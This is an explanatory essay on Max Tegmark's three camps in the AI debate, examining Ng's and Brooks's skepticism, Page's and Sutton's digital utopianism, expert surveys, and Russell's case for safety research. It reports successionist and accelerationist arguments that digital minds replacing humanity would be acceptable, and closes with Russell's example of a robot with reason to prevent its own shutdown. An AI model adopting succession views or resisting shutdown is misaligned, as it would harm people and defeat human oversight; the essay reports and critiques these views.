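# Max Tegmark's three camps in the AI debate: digital utopians, techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement

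## Two questions and three camps: the scheme in Life 3.0

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studied the history of the universe for much of a quarter century before turning to artificial intelligence research. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book for general readers that Knopf published that August, is about what will become of humanity if machines overtake people at every kind of mental work. Experts disagree about this, and in the first chapter Tegmark sorts them into three camps: digital utopians, techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement.

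The title refers to a division of life into three stages. Tegmark defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He calls a living thing's body its hardware, and its skills and knowledge its software. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution shapes both. A bacterium that swims toward sugar is following a rule in its DNA, not one it learned. Humans are Life 2.0, because evolution still shapes their bodies but they can learn new skills after birth, such as French, tennis or a trade. Life 3.0, which did not exist when he wrote, would redesign its hardware as well as its software. Tegmark admits that the borders are fuzzy, and that people with pacemakers might count as Life 2.1. He thinks AI could lead to Life 3.0, since a machine good enough at designing AI could improve itself and then acquire whatever other abilities it lacked.

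Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whether good or bad. A chess program has narrow intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, a usage Tegmark takes from the AI researchers Shane Legg, Mark Gubrud and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term. A system that outplays every grandmaster and drafts better contracts than most lawyers is still not AGI if people remain better at some other cognitive task. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

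Tegmark sees two separate questions in the dispute: when, if ever, such machines will arrive, and what they will mean for humanity.

Digital utopians think AGI is likely this century and will almost certainly turn out well. They see digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark's leading example is Google co-founder Larry Page. Techno-skeptics, among whom he names the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it will not arrive for hundreds of years, so worrying about it now is silly. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, also think AGI is likely this century. They think a good outcome is possible but not assured, and that people will have to secure it through AI safety research.

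The chapter's diagram of the debate includes a fourth group, which Tegmark calls Luddites after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He describes them as opposed to AI and convinced that the outcome will be bad. He does not count them among the three schools of thought, which he thinks deserve to be taken seriously because each includes world-leading experts. The chapter does not name any Luddites or present their arguments.

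| Group | When will AGI come? | Will it be good? | Attitude now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital utopians | Probably this century | Almost certainly | No need to worry |
| Techno-skeptics | Not for hundreds of years | Any answer | No need to worry |
| Beneficial-AI movement | Probably this century | Possibly, with enough safety work | Concern is useful |
| Luddites (not one of the camps) | No date given | No | Oppose AI |

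### Sorting people by their answers

The question of timing comes first. Anyone who thinks AGI won't arrive for hundreds of years is a techno-skeptic, whatever they think of the outcome. People who expect it sooner are utopians, members of the beneficial-AI movement or Luddites, depending on how they answer the second question.

Three invented people show how the scheme works. Anna expects AGI around the year 2400 and feels sure that it will then wipe out humanity. A colleague gives the same date but expects paradise. Both are techno-skeptics, provided they think the matter too remote to bother with today. Ben expects AGI by 2050 and thinks it will probably go well if researchers solve certain safety problems first, and badly if they don't, so he belongs to the beneficial-AI movement. Carla expects AGI in about 150 years and doubts that the outcome will be good. She fits none of the camps,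 because the scheme leaves a gap of more than a century between AGI this century and AGI in "hundreds of years," which in ordinary English means at least two hundred. Counted from 2017, her date falls in the 2160s, inside that gap.

Tegmark defines the techno-skeptics inconsistently. In the diagram's caption they deny that *human-level* AGI will come in the foreseeable future; in the chapter's text and summary they deny that *superhuman* AGI will come for hundreds of years. Carla could pass as a skeptic under the caption, since few people would call the 2160s foreseeable. Someone who expects machines to match humans by 2060 and then stall there for centuries is a skeptic only under the summary. Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, records an interview in which Tegmark mentioned people with a similar view, who think machines will remain tools, never very far beyond humans, and so see no cause for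 worry. Their reason for calm differs from those of the utopians and the skeptics, and the book's three camps leave them out.

Another difficulty is that few careful people predict a single date for superhuman AGI. Most assign probabilities to a range of dates, and Tegmark's case for safety research depends on that range. He argues that as long as nobody can rule out superhuman AGI this century, it makes sense to start work now, because the problems may take decades to solve. He compares this to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Someone who gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving before 2100 can accept this argument, the movement's main one, because it requires only a risk too large to ignore. Yet the summary's definition excludes her from the beneficial-AI movement because it is based on her best guess, which is that AGI won't arrive this century.

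The digital utopians and techno-skeptics, in the first two rows of the table, both advise people not to worry, though Tegmark remarks that they agree on little else. Utopians are calm because they expect AGI to come and to be good, while skeptics are calm because they don't expect it in any period worth planning for. If progress persuades skeptics that AGI is thirty years off, they lose that reason for calm and need to answer the second question, which they could ignore until then and which their earlier position doesn't settle. A count of experts who say "don't worry" would therefore combine two groups who contradict each other about the facts, and it would lose skeptics whenever expected dates moved closer.

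Tegmark also tries to separate these disputes, in which informed people disagree, from quarrels that rest on misunderstanding. Sometimes people argue over "intelligence" but mean different things by it. Others misunderstand the nature of the danger. Newspapers often illustrate AI risk with armed robots and suggest that machines might become conscious or turn evil. Tegmark answers that an AI needs only an internet connection to do harm, not a body. It doesn't need malice either, just as an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric project can kill the ants there without having anything against them. The beneficial-AI movement worries about a very competent system whose goals differ from ours, and it means "goal" only in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has one.

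Some disagreements between the camps are likewise smaller than they appear. Tegmark, who has discussed AI safety with Ng, writes that Ng cares about it but puts near-term problems first because he expects AGI later. Ng's remark likening fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars can suggest otherwise when read alone. The difference here is mostly over the first question, when AGI will arrive.

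One item on Tegmark's list of misconceptions fits badly with the scheme, though. He calls it a myth that we *know* superhuman AGI won't arrive this century, and equally a myth that we know it will. A techno-skeptic who offers "hundreds of years" as a best guess is therefore still part of the legitimate debate, while one who is certain of it believes a myth. The scheme puts both in the same camp because it classifies views on timing by the predicted date, regardless of confidence.

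### Where the scheme came from

Tegmark credits part of the inspiration for his diagram to Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. In a January 2015 essay, Urban asked when superintelligence would arrive and whether it would be good or bad for humanity, and charted expert opinion on both questions. He placed most experts in a group he labeled the Main Camp. By his estimate, over three quarters of the experts fell into two smaller groups within it, Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil in Confident Corner. Those in Anxious Avenue thought both very good and very bad outcomes plausible. Panicked Prairie and Hopeless Hills lay toward the pessimistic edge of the chart, and people who expected a neutral outcome had a separate camp.

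Confident Corner corresponds fairly well to Tegmark's digital utopians, and Anxious Avenue to the beneficial-AI movement. The two schemes differ more in how they treat doubt about dates. Urban described people who expected superintelligence within decades, others who thought it much further off or thought it would probably never come, and a group around the philosopher Nick Bostrom who held that nobody had grounds for certainty either way. Tegmark has no separate camp for that last group or for Urban's neutrals.

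Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, liked the essay and published a long list of corrections to it. Urban had taken 2040 as the year by which experts thought AGI more likely than not. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, pointed out that this figure pooled several surveys, some of them of people who mostly weren't AI scientists, and that the most-cited AI scientists gave a median of 2050. He called the difference small. He objected more strongly to Urban's impression that Kurzweil's critics mostly accept his vision as possible and doubt only that humanity will get there safely. Muehlhauser thought most AI scientists would say that such things obviously can't happen. If he was right, Urban underrated outright disbelief, and Tegmark improved on his account by giving skeptics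 one of the three camps.

In another correction, Muehlhauser wrote that many residents of Anxious Avenue were roughly 65 to 85 percent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He also knew a researcher who put the chance of a very good outcome at about 65 percent and considered the remaining risk well worth reducing. Under Tegmark's second question, all of these people belong to the beneficial-AI movement, because none of them thinks the outcome is settled and all of them want safety research. The camp therefore includes people who expect humanity to survive as well as people who think it probably won't, and a forecast of 85 percent extinction is much closer to the Luddites' view than to Russell's hopeful one.

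Urban supplied a chart, but Tegmark had been working on both questions before the essay came out. In the spring of 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. About thirty people met at the Tegmarks' house that March and agreed that their first big goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. Until then, Tegmark writes, AI researchers had often dismissed talk of risk as Luddite scaremongering, and colleagues who were privately concerned kept quiet for fear of looking like technophobes. This helps to explain why he included Luddites in his diagram, where readers can see that they are separate from the beneficial-AI movement.

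FLI's first conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The organizers barred the press and forbade participants to reveal who had said what. The program, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), separated the two questions three weeks before Urban's essay. On the Sunday morning, speakers discussed how and when human-level AI might come, with an instruction to leave questions about what would happen next until the afternoon. The afternoon session covered the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to improve themselves could rapidly become superintelligent, and which outcomes were likely.

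Tegmark reports a remarkable consensus at the meeting that AI needed more safety research. The significance of this consensus depends on who attended. The organizing committee included Russell and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Some attendees thought AGI was hundreds of years away, but neither Ng nor Brooks is listed among the people in the group photograph. At the end of the Sunday session, the entrepreneur Elon Musk announced a donation for safety research, which Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, put at $10 million. About three hundred teams applied for grants, and a review panel chose thirty-seven.

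The participants also passed around an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by January 11, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The total later passed eleven thousand. Tegmark sums up the letter as redefining the field's goal from undirected intelligence to beneficial intelligence, but the text is milder. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and asks that they do "what we want them to do." It contains no date and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Both a techno-skeptic who wanted more reliable software and a digital utopian could consistently sign it, so the signatures are good evidence of support for safety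 research but not of which camp a signer belonged to.

Tegmark leads one of the camps in his own scheme. He was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) when the book appeared, and the institute's *Our people* now lists him as founder and chair. He is open about this and tells the institute's story in the first chapter and the epilogue. But the names of the camps reflect his position. "Beneficial AI" was the name of FLI's campaign, though Page and Ng would presumably say they want AI to be beneficial too. "Utopian," "skeptic" and "Luddite" are labels he chose for other people, and two of them are faintly insulting.

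## When will it come? The techno-skeptics

The techno-skeptics think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it is too distant to be worth worrying about now. Andrew Ng told Tegmark at a conference in Boston that such worry was a potentially harmful distraction that could slow the progress of AI.

Ng compares killer robots to overpopulation on Mars, a problem that is both distant and slow to develop. People would have to land on Mars, settle there and multiply before crowding became a problem, so there would be decades of warning. Anyone who accepts the comparison is assuming that there would be similar warning before AI became dangerous.

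Rodney Brooks told Tegmark at a birthday party in December 2014 that he was 100 percent sure superhuman AI wouldn't happen in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed afterwards to ask whether he meant 99 percent, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%. Just isn't going to happen."

"Hundreds of years" is Tegmark's own summary of the camp, and neither remark gives that timescale. Tegmark was 47 at the time of the party, so Brooks was ruling out perhaps the next half century, and the Mars comparison contains no date. The step from "very hard" to "hundreds of years" is also the weakest in the argument, because the date depends on how fast the field will move as well as on how hard the problem is.

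### Andrew Ng's "many decades"

Ng has been interested in building AGI for much of his career. In 2010, as a professor at Stanford, he proposed that Google train neural networks (AI systems loosely modeled on the brain) with large amounts of data and computing power, and suggested that this could lead to AGI. Google accepted, and he founded the Google Brain team. "I was actually quite bullish about AGI, even back then," he told TIME in September 2023. He still saw no reason why AGI wouldn't arrive someday, but it felt "quite far" off to him.

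His reason is technical. Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that companies have improved largely by making it bigger, and Ng is very confident that making them even bigger won't be enough to reach AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he expected success to come from learning algorithms "likely yet to be invented." In another letter, *AGI Progress Report*, he recalled that IBM's quiz-playing Watson and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had both led people to overestimate the technology behind them. He called the latest year of progress one year in what might be "a 50- or 100-year journey."

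Ng (2026) complained in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that businesses promise AGI within a few quarters by using a much less demanding definition, which misleads students choosing a field and executives choosing investments. He proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work to be done on a computer with internet access, such as training as a call-center operator and then taking calls with feedback. The judge doesn't reveal the task in advance, so developers can't tune a system to it. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

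That February, Ng said in an interview that AGI was still "many decades away," according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He defined AGI much as Tegmark does, and one of his example tasks was learning to drive a truck. A system could pass his January test without being able to learn that, so it might pass long before he expects AGI to arrive.

Counted from the mid-2020s, Ng's journey of 50 to 100 years ends between the 2070s and the 2120s. That range starts in this century and extends into the period after it, which Tegmark's scheme doesn't cover. Ng fits the looser definition of a techno-skeptic in the diagram's caption but not the stricter one in the text, which requires hundreds of years.

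Ng's long timelines no longer explain his calm, either. Tegmark granted that Ng cares about AI safety and attributed their disagreement to Ng's longer timelines. But in December 2023 Ng told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). If Ng gives AGI just a 10 percent chance of arriving early enough in that century to cause extinction, his figure implies at most a one-in-a-million chance that AGI, once built, would do so. His timelines alone can't account for a number that small, so he must also think that AGI would be safe, or easy to make safe.

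In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science," and that the industry promoted them to win publicity and shape regulation. Both claims concern Tegmark's second question, so someone who holds them could believe AGI was five years away and still not worry about it.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published his doubts as dated predictions that other people can check. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He predicted that some things won't happen before a given year and that some will happen by a given year. He labeled others "not in my lifetime," which he defines as not before 2050.

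Brooks's predictions closest to AGI compare machines with animals and children. He expected no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect a robot in his lifetime to understand its own existence, or the existence of humans in the way a six-year-old does. Brooks left all three predictions open in his summer 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

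Brooks thinks people underrate what small children can do. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that no robot could walk into a strange house, open a door with an unfamiliar handle and find its way around, as a four-year-old can. He thinks engineers train robots like video game characters and leave out the forces and inertia that a real body has to manage. He predicted that robot hands will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also argues that language models learn which word is likely to come next rather than facts about the world, and that they lack the lasting memory a coherent agent would need.

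Brooks thinks his 2018 predictions have held up well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic. He had expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research that was already published. Large language models fit that description, although he admits he had no idea it would be them. He had also expected companies to be selling conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, and he now counts that as a miss.

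But Brooks scores his own predictions. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but aren't what everyone had promised, such as robotaxis that still rely on remote human helpers. A prediction that something will come "no earlier than" a given year can fail only if the technology arrives early, so a list full of them favors a pessimist. His record is good evidence that he understands how slowly robots and vehicles reach the public, but weaker evidence about AGI, because his predictions about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old have not yet come due.

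"Not before 2050" could mean 2051 or 2300. Brooks was more specific in Martin Ford's book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), where he chose 2200 as the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. That was 182 years away, close enough to "hundreds of years" that he fits the camp much better on timing than Ng does.

Brooks now makes a different argument. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he says forecasters confuse processes that run at different speeds. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, while hype can spread within months. Software typically needs twenty years or more to reach mass use, and technologies that reshaped the world's economy needed more than fifty years of deployment at scale. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these periods,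 Brooks called that the "this time is different mistake." He could be right about deployment even if a laboratory built AGI next year, although a machine able to plan and run its own rollout might speed it up.

### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark first answers the skeptics with examples of experts who wrongly dismissed future technologies. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, arguably the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called nuclear energy "moonshine," less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called talk of space travel "utter bilge."

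One can also list promises that failed, and Tegmark does. A paragraph earlier he asks what happened to the promised fusion power plants and flying cars. He also quotes the founders of AI research, who expected ten people to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or machine self-improvement in the summer of 1956. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a forum essay, adds the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. We can't learn much from either list without knowing how many denials and promises experts have made and what share of them failed. Even the Rutherford story partly supports the skeptics, since nine years passed between Szilard's idea and the first working reactor.

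Still, Tegmark claims only that nobody can confidently put the probability of superhuman AGI this century at zero. His few examples of great scientists who were certain and wrong are enough to cast doubt on Brooks's 100 percent certainty that it won't happen. They don't weaken Ng's position, because Ng never claimed certainty.

Tegmark's second answer is that no law of physics forbids AGI, because a brain is quarks and electrons arranged to compute. This is a good reply to people who say AGI will never come, but it doesn't show whether the wait is twenty years or three hundred. Neither of the two skeptics he names says "never," and Brooks has called human beings "an existence proof of the possibility of intelligent entities" (quoted in Buteau).

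### Polls and forecasts

The third answer is that experts disagree in surveys. Tegmark cites a poll of AI researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on the year by which human-level AGI would be at least 50 percent likely. The median answer was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. The sample was small and unusual. The group photograph shows about eighty people, many of them not AI researchers, and all had accepted an invitation from an institute already worried about AI.

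One of the people in the photograph, Katja Grace, went on to lead much larger surveys. In 2023 she and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares the survey with other forecasts. Language models drafted the report and people checked it.

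| Who made the forecast | When | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in Puerto Rico | 2015 | Human-level AGI | 2055 |
| Respondents to Grace's survey | 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| Respondents to Grace's survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Respondents to Grace's survey | 2022 | Full automation of labor | 2164 |
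| Respondents to Grace's survey | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | By early 2026 | AGI, under various definitions | 2030s |

In the 2023 survey, respondents' median date for machines beating people at every task was 2047, but their median for the automation of all labor was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. But Grace and her colleagues had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Under Tegmark's scheme, the same experts would therefore count as expecting AGI this century on the first question but fall into the gap between his camps on the second.

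So the exact years deserve little trust, but the shift toward earlier dates deserves more. It appears under both of Grace's questions, on prediction markets and in models that extrapolate from computing power. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, though they have an interest in saying so. The researchers in Grace's survey answered two years before it was published in a journal in October 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since they answered.

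The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index is among the available measures closest to Ng's proposed test, although his would also involve training, feedback and tasks that the judge invents.

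Robots have made progress too. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid robot companies had not shown their robots doing any practical work. That November Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, which is much tidier than the homes Brooks has in mind. His prediction about hands also has nine years left.

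These results don't show when AGI will arrive, but a skeptic who still thinks it is centuries away now has to explain why the remaining work will take so much longer than the work already done.

### What skeptics dispute now

Few of the people journalists call AI skeptics in 2026 argue that AGI is centuries away. Many object to how the industry is pursuing it. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress toward general intelligence, has said that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models, as Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Such a delay would hardly matter to someone who expected AGI to take centuries. Language models have also done well on his organization's puzzles lately. When ARC Prize launched its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment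 and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, caused a stir in October 2025 with what Roytburg (2025) called a sobering assessment of progress toward AGI. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, titled the podcast episode "AGI is still a decade away." That forecast would have placed Karpathy among the most optimistic forecasters in 2017, but by late 2025 it sounded cautious. The forum essay that lists Hinton's failed prediction likewise argues only against AGI by 2032.

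Others object to particular predictions of doom. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, rejected the idea that AI might kill everyone within five years. But he also wrote, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks. A member of the beneficial-AI movement who expects AGI in 2045 could agree with him on all these points.

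Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while recent research papers argued that it hadn't. The two sides could agree on everything that current systems can do and still answer Tegmark's first question differently.

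The disagreement over jobs has even less to do with when AGI arrives. Ng said in October 2026 that AI was unlikely to cause mass job losses and would create opportunities for workers who learn new skills, according to IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026). Brooks would add that businesses change slowly. Both claims concern how employers and workers will respond to AI over the coming years, and a person can consistently make them whether they expect AGI in 2035 or 2200.

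## Will it be good? Digital utopians against the beneficial-AI movement

On July 18, 2015, Elon Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave a party in California's Napa Valley. The guests included Tegmark and Larry Page, who was then running Google. Late in the evening, Page and Musk began to argue about whether intelligent machines would be good, not about when they would arrive. They argued into the early hours of the morning as more guests gathered around them.

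Tegmark reports that Page defended the utopian view of digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. Page argued that if people let digital minds be free and don't try to stop or enslave them, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it could do so only in digital form. He worried mainly that "AI paranoia" would delay this future and that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist," meaning that Musk treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

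The claim about the galaxy is plausible. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would need about a million years to cross the Milky Way, and software would survive the trip much better than bodies. But this is no reason to hurry, since a few decades of safety work hardly matter on a journey that long. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that for someone who wants the universe to hold as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The claim also leaves open which digital minds should make the journey, and whether humans could stay at home in peace while they did.

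The charge of specieism comes from animal ethics. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. If a digital mind can suffer or enjoy its life, its interests deserve weight by the same reasoning. But someone who cares equally about biological and digital minds can still object to digital minds killing eight billion people. The charge is therefore no answer to Musk's question, which was whether that would happen.

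### Page's view at second hand

The public knows Page's position almost entirely through other people's accounts. His own public remarks about AI mostly concern Tegmark's first question. In February 2007, for example, he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale and that it wasn't as far off as people thought.

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), drew on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. In its account, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines eventually. Many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources, and the best would win. Tegmark mentions neither the merger nor the competition. The competition matters more because it suggests a reason for Page's confidence. He may have thought that if the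 best minds win, there is nothing to fear from letting them compete. But a contest for resources selects minds that are good at getting resources, and these may not be good in any other sense.

Musk has told the story several times, and his later versions make Page look worse. In 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that it was "at least my perception" that Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough (Fortune, 2023). In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he had co-founded in 2015. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he told the court that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Tegmark, who was there for the debate in Napa, reports nothing so blunt. Musk may have been recalling another conversation, since he and Page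 often talked about AI at Page's house. He also had money at stake. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a specieist. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's conduct, not Page's opinions.

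Accounts of the quarrel differ even on its date. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013, as IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* points out, and has Musk answer that yes, he is pro-human. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal essay, puts it in 2017, the year *Life 3.0* came out. Tegmark's date is the best of the three, because he was present and Metz and colleagues independently give the same month.

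### Merging with machines or giving way to them

Tegmark also names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Richard Sutton as digital utopians. They disagree about what will happen to humans.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, and he described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have displaced it. He also imagined that individuals could move their minds into machines, with a robot surgeon replacing the brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation of it. But in *Robot* (1999) he wrote that humans should give their mechanical children every advantage and bow out when humans could no longer contribute. He hoped the machines would provide for humans in retirement, as grown children sometimes look after their parents.

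Kurzweil expects humans to become the superintelligence rather than be succeeded by it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a "singularity" after which the distinction between human and machine would no longer mean much. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects tiny robots in the brain to connect people's thinking to computers. Both books discuss at length how the same technologies could cause disasters, so he is less carefree than the label "utopian" implies. His picture also depends on timing, because if AI becomes superintelligent years before anyone can safely connect a brain to it, merging won't protect people during those years.

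Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He defended digital utopianism at Tegmark's Puerto Rico conference. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Patel an argument that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable." It has four steps:

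1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view or decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The third step depends largely on the first, because researchers could stop if everyone agreed to stop. States have agreed to limit some technologies, such as biological weapons, without a world government. Sutton could reply that a ban on AI research would have to last forever, because a single failure would be enough for succession. That is fair, but a ban that lasted a century would still matter a great deal to the people alive during it. The fourth step is a generalization from how humans came to dominate other animals. It is less certain for machines, because their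 designers have some influence over what they pursue.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good. Sutton accepts this. He told Patel that both good and bad outcomes are possible, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. That is much weaker than "almost certain to be good." But according to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. His place among Tegmark's camps depends on which statement one takes as his view.

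Sutton's attitude has changed less than his forecast. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI is exaggerated and that it is stoked by "certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) argued for decentralized cooperation and against centralized control based on fear. Like Page, he objects to enslaving digital minds. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some might be better regarded as citizens than as tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

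Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. This is close to Tegmark's story of Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Tegmark also hopes that life will spread through a mostly lifeless cosmos, and he writes that Life 3.0 could enable the universe to "fulfill its potential and wake up fully." He shares most of the utopians' ambition but rejects their assurance that things will go well without special effort.

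### Successionists and accelerationists

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for digital minds to take over from humanity. Moravec held this view long before the word was common, and Sutton holds a conditional version. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted on Slashdot, Sutton said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would be OK. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the same essayist that few people believe AI should replace humanity, but those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence."

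Some successionists are less confident than Page. Daniel Faggella, who organizes discussions on the subject, argues that humanity should aim for a "worthy successor," a machine intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. He thinks it would need to be conscious, among other things. He also shares the beneficial-AI movement's attitude to risk, and thinks a careless race could produce an unworthy successor.

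Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos." The founders hold that technology and markets together drive an unstoppable growth of intelligence, and that people should speed it up. They wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence and life. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes press reports about the movement next to the story of Page and Musk. Page and the e/acc founders both oppose restraint and trust competition to pick the winners. But many people who adopted the label wanted only cheaper energy and lighter regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, who praised the movement in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), called the combination of technology and markets perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, so he could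 support all of Page's policies and still be horrified by Moravec's future.

### Russell's answer

Stuart Russell was hopeful about AI when he met Tegmark in a Paris café in June 2014, but he thought researchers first had to answer some crucial questions. The central one is how to give a machine the right goals. Intelligence in Tegmark's sense can serve any goal, so a more intelligent machine is better at achieving its goal, whether or not people would like the result. Russell's example in *Human Compatible* (2019) is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on. A highly capable machine with a foolish goal could win easily, so Page's faith that the best minds would win offers no protection.

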